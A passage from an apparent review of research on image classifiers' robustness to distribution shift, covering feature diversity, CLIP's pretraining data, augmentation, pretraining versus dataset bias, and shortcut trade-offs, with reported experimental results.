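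The wide network and the ten separate networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the ten networks scored 11 points higher on iNaturalist with fewer parameters. Neither size nor ImageNet accuracy can explain that difference. Training four networks together as a single model gave a much smaller gain than training them separately, because the joint model relied almost entirely on one of the four. When measured separately, the four jointly trained networks differed in accuracy by as much as 73 points.

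A single training run can also find useful features and later lose them. Zhang and Bottou trained one network with large steps and saved five copies at regular intervals. On tasks with only a few labelled examples per class, the joined features of these copies did about as well as those of five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single copy. In other experiments, fine-tuning the joined networks as one model in a single run gave poor results, apparently because it made the features less rich again.

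Most of these experiments test learning on a new task rather than robustness, because the final classifier trains on labelled examples of the new data and can learn which features still work. During an unexpected shift, a model has no such examples, so it may keep relying on features that no longer work.

Zhang and Bottou tested robustness directly by training networks to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and testing them on slides from another. When they chose the settings using only data from the training hospitals, single networks averaged 66.6% accuracy at the new hospital. The joined features of five networks reached 75.0%, and those of 20 reached 76.5%. The standard deviation between repeated runs fell from 9.8 points for single networks to 0.5 for sets of 20.

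A single network trained to reproduce the outputs of 20 networks reached 73.2% accuracy, so most of the gain didn't depend on running all 20 at once. The best result, 78.2%, came from an earlier method called Bonsai, which reweights the training data to make successive networks find different features. Bonsai used only two rounds, so deliberately searching for different features may be more effective than many random restarts. But all these tests used one kind of shift, a change of hospital, and don't show whether the same features would help against other kinds of shift.

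### Looking for signs of robustness inside models

If one property makes models robust, it might be visible in their internal representations. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) looked for such a property in 39 models (not the same 39 that Djolonga and colleagues tested). Sixteen were robust versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP can then classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. The other models included the same networks after fine-tuning on ImageNet, networks trained only on ImageNet labels, and three non-robust CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures.

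Many of the robust models had outlier features, which are components of the internal representation with far larger values than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected them with kurtosis. For an image whose representation has values h₁ to h_d, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

(1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴.

Kurtosis, averaged here over the ImageNet test images, is about 3 for normally distributed values. Because it uses a fourth power, a few extreme values raise it sharply. The non-robust models were all close to 3, while most of the robust CLIP models were far above it.

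High kurtosis therefore indicated robustness in this sample, but low kurtosis did not rule it out. Crabbé and colleagues also tested CoCa, another family of models trained on images and text. Fine-tuning the smaller CoCa model on ImageNet reduced its kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6 and its effective robustness from 24 points to 14. The model lost its outlier features but kept more than half of its robustness.

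Crabbé and colleagues suggest that outlier features and robustness both result from large and diverse pretraining data, so outlier features may not cause robustness. In that case, a tester could use kurtosis to help identify robust models without shifted data, but adding outlier features to a model would not necessarily make it more robust.

They also counted the concepts that each model's representation encodes, using labelled images of 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials. A concept counted as encoded if at least one of the directions used by the final classifier separated images with the concept from images without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. Robust CLIP models encoded many more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet labels. But so did two of the three non-robust CLIP models, whose average accuracy on the shifted test sets was only 9%. The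 third was trained on image tags as well as titles and descriptions, and it encoded barely more concepts than the network trained on labels. The number of concepts seems to depend on the text used in training rather than on robustness.

This result is evidence against the simplest version of the feature-richness explanation, in which encoding more concepts makes a model more robust. However, the concept count differs from feature richness in Zhang and Bottou's sense because it includes concepts irrelevant to the ImageNet labels and doesn't measure whether features that identify the same class would remain predictive under different shifts.

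Crabbé and colleagues found that about a fifth of the directions in a robust CLIP model's representation were enough to preserve both its accuracy and its effective robustness. Those directions could hold one general property or separate features for each shift. We can't determine which from this study, because it uses each model's average accuracy over five shifted test sets. The factor analysis by Wenzel and colleagues also leaves open whether robustness is one trait.

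### Features that interfere with one another

Having useful features is not enough if a network mixes them with irrelevant ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that this mixing can happen even when the background is uncorrelated with the label and so offers no shortcut. In their mathematical model, each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, which have the same distribution for both labels. The core features alone are enough to classify every example.

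The problem comes from neurons that are active mainly for one class. When such a neuron learns to recognise cows, each training step moves its weights towards the cow images that activate it. These images also contain background, so the neuron learns some of that too. If it were equally active for both classes, the background parts of the updates would cancel. They do cancel in a purely linear network, and Zhang and colleagues proved that such a network doesn't have the problem.

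The contamination does little harm while the background stays the same. In the mathematical model's shifted data, the background features are negative instead of positive, so they reduce the neuron's response even though the cow hasn't changed, and the network makes errors.

This could help explain why it is hard to copy robustness from one network to another. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to match how robust pretrained models, including CLIP, represent the training images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and tested it on shifted data. The copies roughly matched the originals' in-distribution accuracy, but on the ImageNet shifts they closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between standard networks and the originals. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in different styles.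 So networks whose features nearly match on familiar images can still differ on unfamiliar ones, as Zhang and Bottou's definitions allow.

Contamination could affect robustness to many shifts because it comes from how networks learn in general. But how much a given shift harms a network depends on which background features the network has learned and which of them the shift changes.

### One trait or a store of invariances

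Rich features could produce a common factor even if each one protects against a different shift. Suppose that two features survive each shift, a different pair each time, and that a model is robust to the shift if it has at least one of them. If a model has each possible feature with probability r, its chance of being robust to any given shift is

1 − (1 − r)².

If r is 0.2 for half of the models and 0.6 for the other half, the chance that a model is robust to a given shift is 36% in the first half and 84% in the second. Within each half, robustness to one shift is unrelated to robustness to another, but across all the models the correlation is 0.24.

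The exact value depends on the numbers chosen, but it is similar to the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found between artificial and natural shifts. A factor analysis of such models could find a common factor, and models with more features would be more robust on average. But different features would protect against different shifts, so feature richness would be a single trait only in the sense that a model can have more or less of it.

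The tissue-slide experiment suggests that robustness also depends on which features a model has. The single networks had the same design, training data and settings, so they probably had similar numbers of features, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely from run to run.

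## Experiments that vary the pretraining data

Researchers can isolate the effect of pretraining data by changing only the data. Most of these experiments involve CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In 2021, it became the first model to do much better on many natural distribution shifts at once than expected from its ImageNet accuracy.

### CLIP and the case for diverse data

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web. They tested it as a zero-shot classifier, without training it on labelled ImageNet examples. They used seven shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, two sets of video frames, ImageNet Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions). On average, the gap between accuracy on ImageNet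 and accuracy under a shift was up to 75% smaller for CLIP than for standard models.

If robustness is one general trait, a model should improve on sketches, unusual poses and video frames together, as CLIP did. Diverse training data was the leading candidate for the common factor. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found that among models with more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet, those with positive effective robustness were mainly ones trained on much more data than usual. But CLIP also differed from earlier models in its use of captions, its training objective and its lack of ImageNet training.

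CLIP was robust partly because it had not been trained on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using the ImageNet training set, accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and also rose on ImageNetV2. But accuracy fell on the other four sets of still images, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R), and hardly changed on the video frames. The features did not change, so CLIP's robustness depended partly on how the final classifier used them.

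### More data and longer training

In 2020, Djolonga and colleagues tested the effect of scale by pretraining a large network on subsets of ImageNet-21K, from 1 million to 13 million images, and fine-tuning each version on ImageNet. Going from the smallest subset and 112,000 training steps to the full set and 1.12 million steps cut the error rate by 20–30% on most shifted test sets. The gain was smallest on one of the video test sets. With fewer than the full 13 million images, training for 1.12 million steps gave lower accuracy than training for 457,000.

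They also made an artificial dataset in which the size, position and rotation of an object vary separately. Networks became less sensitive to all three as the pretraining set and the network grew, so one intervention improved three invariances.

These results fit both accounts. Djolonga and colleagues also measured errors, not effective robustness, so some of the improvement may be predictable from higher ImageNet accuracy alone.

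### Ruling out other explanations

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, captions during training, written class descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for giving matching images and captions similar representations and mismatched ones different representations.

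To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. On most shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend line, far below the original CLIP. Starting with the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

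They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They pretrained a network on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

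The other candidate explanations did not account for CLIP's robustness either. In more than 100 experiments with different class descriptions, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, as it would if one mixed CLIP's answers with random guesses. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness. For dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that removing training images at random lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

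The remaining explanation was the training distribution, which they described as more diverse. But they compared different datasets without varying diversity itself, so the experiments don't establish which property of the data matters.

The conclusion about captions is also disputed. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues the opposite. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that more varied training images made both CLIP and ordinary classifiers more robust, but CLIP consistently did better. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), language guidance made small-scale models more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but also on ordinary test sets, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Fang and colleagues.

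Captions may also help with some shifts more than others. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied training sets in which some classes are far more common than others. With more descriptive captions, CLIP's accuracy on a class depended less on how often the class appeared in training. More varied images within each class also helped.

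Researchers measure CLIP's advantage by its effective robustness, which treats ImageNet as the in-distribution test even though zero-shot CLIP learned from other data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) reports that using ImageNet or YFCC as the reference leads to contradictory conclusions, and proposes predicting accuracy under a shift from accuracy on both. Crabbé and colleagues note that when YFCC is added as a reference, none of the models studied, including CLIP, is significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore come from judging it by a test that favours ImageNet models. Comparisons between CLIP models with different training data are less affected by this problem.

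### Data sources with different strengths

If diversity acts through one common factor, a good data source should help on most shifts. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained the same kind of CLIP model on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and WIT (from Wikipedia).

No pretraining source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet Sketch, while RedCaps gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, models trained on any of the six sources followed the same trend line. A single ranking of the sources by robustness would therefore be wrong for at least some of these shifts, as the bundle account predicts.

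Nguyen and colleagues then mixed sources. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had a trend line between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing their data equally.

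They proved a version of this result for linear classifiers with two classes. Let θ be the direction in which the classes differ in the training data, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding directions in the original and shifted test sets. With probit-transformed accuracies, the slope of the trend line is approximately

ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how clearly the classes differ in each test set relative to the noise. The slope doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Mixing two sources averages their directions, so the slope for the mixture lies between their slopes.

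For example, suppose that ρ₁ = ρ₂ and that the directions for the two test sets are 0° and 60°. A source at 10° gives a slope of 0.65, and a source at 30° gives a slope of 1, meaning no loss of accuracy. An equal mixture of the two points at 20° and has a slope of 0.82. Adding the 10° source to the 30° source therefore makes the model less robust, even though it makes the training data more varied.

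This is evidence against the idea that variety in itself improves robustness. A mixture may still be sensible when the shift is unknown, because it avoids the worst result on each test set. All six sources were already fairly broad, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of moving from a narrow dataset to a broad one.

### Removing sketches from the training data

CLIP could also do well on sketches because its training data included similar ones. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a web dataset of about 400 million captioned images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images. The ImageNet training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them.

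They combined a reduced LAION set of about 200 million images with the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images.

A CLIP model trained on the remaining data scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, compared with 50.2% before the removal. The expected score for ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy is only about 14%. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.4% on ImageNet-R and changed by less than one point on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Near-copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

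On its own, this result favours a broad ability over coverage of particular images, but the procedure removed a sketch only if it closely resembled a test image, so millions of other drawings remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) later estimated that renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics, made up at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study removed those closest to all six of its test sets.

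In the later study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the whole category. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, mainly by whether an image kept its fine texture. With strict thresholds, they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong type from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy on these cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained on datasets of equal size.

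| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, and slightly more accurate on photographs. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, was about the same as that of models trained on ordinary LAION data. The relative drop in accuracy on renditions was nearly constant for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

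One component of the training data therefore produced much of the robustness to one group of shifts and almost none of the robustness to another, as the bundle account predicts. But the separation isn't complete, because some features learned from photographs also helped with renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

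### Styles and combinations absent from training

Kempf and colleagues tested whether training on some image styles helps with another style that is absent from the training data. They used photographs and five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw, a set of very simple drawings. They kept the model, training procedure and class distribution the same and used datasets of similar size. The accuracies below are for sketches of one fixed group of objects.

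| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, with sketches of other objects that are possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches only of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on other styles gave about 43% of the improvement that came from training on everything, so diversity helped by doing more than including the test style. Some added styles helped much more than others, and a few slightly lowered accuracy. On Quickdraw, no mixture that lacked drawings of the tested objects worked. Kempf and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of shared features, because the network processed Quickdraw images too differently from the others.

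Adding sketches of some of the test classes to the training data made the model slightly less accurate on the other classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to classify any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. Accuracy was higher when the added sketches showed only objects outside the test, which supports this explanation. More varied training data can therefore introduce a new spurious correlation.

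*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also finds an effect beyond direct coverage. It tested models on new combinations of familiar properties in datasets of simple shapes and coloured digits. Accuracy rose with the number of different values a property took in training, even when each value appeared in the same number of combinations. However, adding values this way also increased the total number of combinations.

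### Which aspects of diversity matter

A dataset can be more diverse because it has more kinds of object, more variety within each kind or finer labels. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, varied these properties separately from the number of images. They pretrained networks mainly on altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and tested them on photographs from other cameras. They measured robustness by comparing the trend lines.

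The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, but 25,000 images gave a clear improvement. Finer labels helped somewhat. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered robustness slightly, but pretraining with only five broad classes was still much better than no pretraining.

The variety of the pretraining data had surprisingly little effect on robustness. With the total fixed at 60,000 images, networks pretrained on four times as many classes were no more robust than networks pretrained on four times as many images per class. Cutting the number of subclasses within each class to a third also made no difference. Networks pretrained only on inanimate objects were as robust as those pretrained only on animals, although the task was to identify animals. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently varied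 set of classes teaches the useful invariances.

The content of the images still mattered somewhat. Pretraining on abstract fractal patterns helped much less than pretraining on the same number of photographs. Realistic pictures from an image generator worked as well as photographs with 150,000 images, but slightly worse with a million.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that quantity matters when they removed images from the data used before fine-tuning. The earlier evidence that dataset size doesn't affect effective robustness came from removing images from the main training set, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The benefit of more pretraining images also levelled off. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, CLIP models pretrained on up to 400 million images lay on the same trend line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million.

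Almost all of this evidence concerns one shift, a change of camera. Pretraining doesn't change the trend line for satellite images, as Miller and colleagues had found. Ramanujan and colleagues add that it changes the line for only some pairs of picture styles. They leave open why pretraining helps on some shifts and not others.

### Failures that pretraining can and cannot prevent

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, fitted trend lines to 78 models trained only on ImageNet, then measured the effective robustness of 55 models pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models gained substantially on ImageNet Sketch, but none gained more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

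Their explanation is that pretraining helps models extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but doesn't correct biases in those data. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using daytime photographs. It has to extrapolate to classify photographs taken at night, and pretraining may have taught it features that don't depend on the light. If instead 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model can learn to tell them apart by the setting. If it does, it will fail when the proportions reverse, even though every combination of animal and setting was in the data.

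They derived this distinction from logistic regression, a linear classifier. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W, so that some directions never vary. Training by gradient descent from initial weights w₀ leads to final weights

w = w\* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W),

where w\* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so it can't change them in any direction that the inputs lack. If a feature is always zero during fine-tuning, its weight stays at the value pretraining gave it, and this value affects predictions once the feature appears. If the feature varies during fine-tuning, the data determine its weight and the starting value has no lasting effect.

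The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, whose features can also change during fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on four artificial shifts of ImageNet. Two involved biases: a colour tint that matched the class only in the fine-tuning data, and a change in how common each class was. The other two required models to extrapolate to random tints absent from fine-tuning and to upside-down images. Pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the two extrapolation shifts but almost none on the two bias shifts, regardless of how strong the biases were.

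For natural shifts, they trained a classifier to identify which images could plausibly have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the images classified as unlike ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, it helped little with either group. They suggest that ImageNetV2 may contain harder examples but requires little extrapolation. This is plausible, but it means that pretraining won't necessarily help with images their classifier judges to be unlike ImageNet.

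These experiments are strong evidence against pretraining as the source of a single robustness trait, because such a trait should also have helped with the misleading tint. The results are compatible with a narrower common factor that covers many kinds of extrapolation. They are also compatible with separate invariances learned from particular pretraining images, since web data may well include tinted and upside-down pictures.

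The limit on ImageNetV2 applies to models after fine-tuning. As Fang and colleagues note, zero-shot CLIP models lost only about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. A zero-shot model can't learn biases from ImageNet, although it can still rely on spurious correlations in its pretraining data.

If extrapolation and bias are separate problems, remedies for them should help on different images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, using fine-tuning data from 2002–2012 and test data from 2016–2017, and measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst. One remedy was to start from CLIP. The other was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's final layer on data balanced between groups. Each gave some effective robustness, and both together gave more. The two remedies corrected largely separate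 sets of images, and the combination corrected most of each set. The benefit of pretraining here is consistent with the unchanged trend line for satellite images, because accuracy in the worst region can improve without a similar change in the average.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried removing the bias from the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model that predicts hair colour can learn to rely on gender. Fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on the whole collection gave little effective robustness for the worst group. They then made a set of 64 images of women, half of them originals and half copies with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on these images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Models without pretraining also became more robust when trained on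 such edited data, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy and were worse at generalizing from women to men.

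## Experiments that train against one shift and test on others

Training a network against one shift and testing it on others compares the two accounts more directly than a correlation does, because the researcher chooses what changes in training. If robustness is one trait, training against one shift should also protect against other shifts in general, but if it is a bundle, the protection should extend only to shifts that require the same invariance.

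Even if training against one shift doesn't improve robustness to others, a model's robustness to each shift could still have a general part as well as a part specific to that shift. Training on noise, for example, may raise only the part specific to noise. That result would prove only that a network can learn one invariance without the others.

### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate network on each of several distortions, such as low contrast, blur and noise, and tested each network on all the distortions. The networks sorted photographs into 16 everyday classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. Two of the distortions look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel's brightness, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white.

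Networks consistently beat human observers on the distortion they had trained on. On other distortions, they sometimes did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary photographs and sometimes did worse. A network trained on either kind of noise performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to one they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out only one kind of noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Each network could handle eight distortions at once, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure.

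Geirhos and colleagues turned the images grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the uniform-noise test harder. The network that had not trained on this noise had trained on grey images and low-contrast images, but with only one distortion at a time, so part of its failure may come from the combination.

### Texture and geography

Training on more varied changes to images can protect against shifts that those changes don't imitate. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. AugMix combines simple operations, such as moving the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment disturbs the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or sharpen pictures,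 then passes the image through it.

AugMix and DeepAugment don't use any of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but together they raised accuracy on it by about 19 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. AugMix and DeepAugment together also raised accuracy on the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 92%, so this was a gain in robustness.

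The benefit did not extend to images from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on French storefronts. The table compares accuracy on the French storefronts with accuracy on renditions.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | North American storefronts | French storefronts |
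|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 36.1% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 71.5% | 42.6% |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 70.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 69.5% | 40.9% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 73.4% | 44.6% |

Accuracy was 28.6 to 29.5 points lower in France than in North America with every training method. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly stops networks from relying on texture, or that existing augmentations are not varied enough to imitate a different style of building.

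In tests on photographs of clothes, the size, viewpoint, zoom and hidden portion of each item varied. Most gains under a shift matched gains on unshifted photographs. A method's purpose also predicted its effect poorly. Random erasure, which blanks out rectangles to imitate hidden parts, raised the precision score for heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer, which targets texture, raised it to 43.2.

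Augmentation improved accuracy on renditions but usually made little difference on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K showed the opposite pattern. A single general factor can't explain this by itself, because the method that raised it more should have helped more on both test sets. Ordinary accuracy probably doesn't explain it either, since AugMix raised ordinary accuracy almost as much as pretraining did.

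### Removing one shortcut and strengthening another

A shortcut is a spurious attribute that a model uses to predict the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that removing one shortcut may make a model depend more on another. They built a dataset of car images with two shortcuts, in which the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The two shortcuts are independent among cars of the same type.

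A trade-off is likely because a model loses no training accuracy by switching from both cues to one. Both cues are right in 90.25% of the images, both are wrong in 0.25%, and they disagree in the other 9.5%. A model that uses both and guesses when they disagree is right 95% of the time, as often as a model that uses only one. If a training method removes the background cue, the model can therefore rely entirely on the object, and it still gains little from using the car.

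Li and colleagues report that many methods designed to remove one shortcut strengthen others. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced several shortcuts without strengthening others. It uses a separate augmentation for each type of shortcut, so someone has to know in advance which types the data contain.

They also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images to reduce its use of texture, which suggests that it relied more on the watermark.

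However, the ImageNet test set has only 50 pictures of cartons, so the difference between 40 and 52 points comes from six images. Over all classes, the watermark lowered the restyled network's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network, although the restyled network was also much less accurate without the watermark (60.1%). Four other augmentations, including AugMix, reduced both the overall loss of accuracy and the rise on cartons, even though none targets watermarks. So training against one shortcut can strengthen others, but it doesn't always.

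Shortcuts can also compete when nobody tries to remove them. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on images with a misleading background, a misleading watermark or both. The background alone hurt performance more than the watermark alone. Networks trained with both fell in between, apparently because the watermark made them rely less on the background.

If protecting a model against one shift weakens it against another, the two kinds of robustness will correlate negatively. The bundle account doesn't require a result this far from a general trait, since separate invariances could be uncorrelated.

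### Methods that seem to help everywhere

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger experiment. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data, using more than 100,000 models. Five controlled datasets, from simple coloured shapes to celebrity photographs, let them create three kinds of shift:

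- a spurious correlation, such as a colour that matches the shape in nearly all the training images
- a shortage, where some values of an attribute are rare in training
- an unseen value, such as a colour that appears only in the test images

They also combined these shifts and added three real datasets, of wildlife, satellite images and tissue slides. They found that a method which improves accuracy under one shift tends to improve it under the others, even if its designers had only one kind of shift in mind. This need not conflict with Kaur and colleagues' theorem that no fixed independence constraint suits every type of spurious attribute, because most of the 26 methods don't impose one.

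The finding concerns average changes in accuracy compared with a basic ResNet18 network. Better classification in general can produce such gains, and there is direct evidence that it accounts for part of them, because every augmentation also raised accuracy when the training and test data had the same distribution. A better test would subtract each method's gain on unshifted data from its gain under each shift and check whether the remainders agree across shifts.

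The small training sets make this explanation more plausible. Most of the controlled sets had fewer than 1,200 images, and some had fewer than 100. Augmentation creates extra examples, which are especially useful when a set has so few images.

The three real datasets provide a check. The table gives each method's average accuracy minus ResNet18's, in percentage points, for networks trained from scratch and for networks pretrained on ImageNet. PnD is designed to counter spurious correlations, and L2D learns its own augmentations to prepare a network for unseen styles.

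| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Real, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet augmentation | +6.8 | −5.1 | −1.0 | +4.8 |
| AugMix | +6.6 | −1.9 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| RandAugment | +9.0 | −2.0 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| AutoAugment | +7.2 | −1.8 | +4.3 | +8.7 |
| L2D | +4.0 | −1.2 | +1.1 | +6.6 |
| PnD | +5.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | −2.6 | −14.4 | −1.3 | −3.7 |

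Without pretraining, all four augmentations clearly improved accuracy on the controlled data, but none did on the real data. The losses of about two points on the real data are within the reported uncertainty, but gains of seven to nine points would have been visible. With pretraining, the augmentations helped on the real data. Jeon and colleagues compared 20 trained methods and architectures, and the rank correlation between their average accuracies on the controlled and real data was only 0.29 without pretraining and 0.54 with it.

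Other large comparisons also found less consistency. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Wiles and colleagues in which pretraining and augmentation often helped, but the best method varied with the dataset and the shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* cites a 2022 study by Ye and colleagues in which methods that beat ordinary training on one type of shift often did poorly on another. The consistency that Jeon and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence for a general trait, though it is evidence against the idea that every method protects only against the shift it was made for.

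### Mild and severe versions of one shift

A network may need different features at different strengths of the same shift, but the evidence so far treats noise, a change of country or a new background as one shift each. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* tested the effect of strength using handwritten digits with ten levels of noise. It trained networks on only clean digits and digits with the lightest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 alternatives.

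The models that did best at the fourth level lost more than 10% of their accuracy at the fifth, where other models did much better. Maps of the image regions that influenced two of the models suggest why. The model from ordinary training relied on small local details, which are still readable under moderate noise but not under heavy noise. The model from the method that did best under the heaviest noise relied more on the digit's overall shape.

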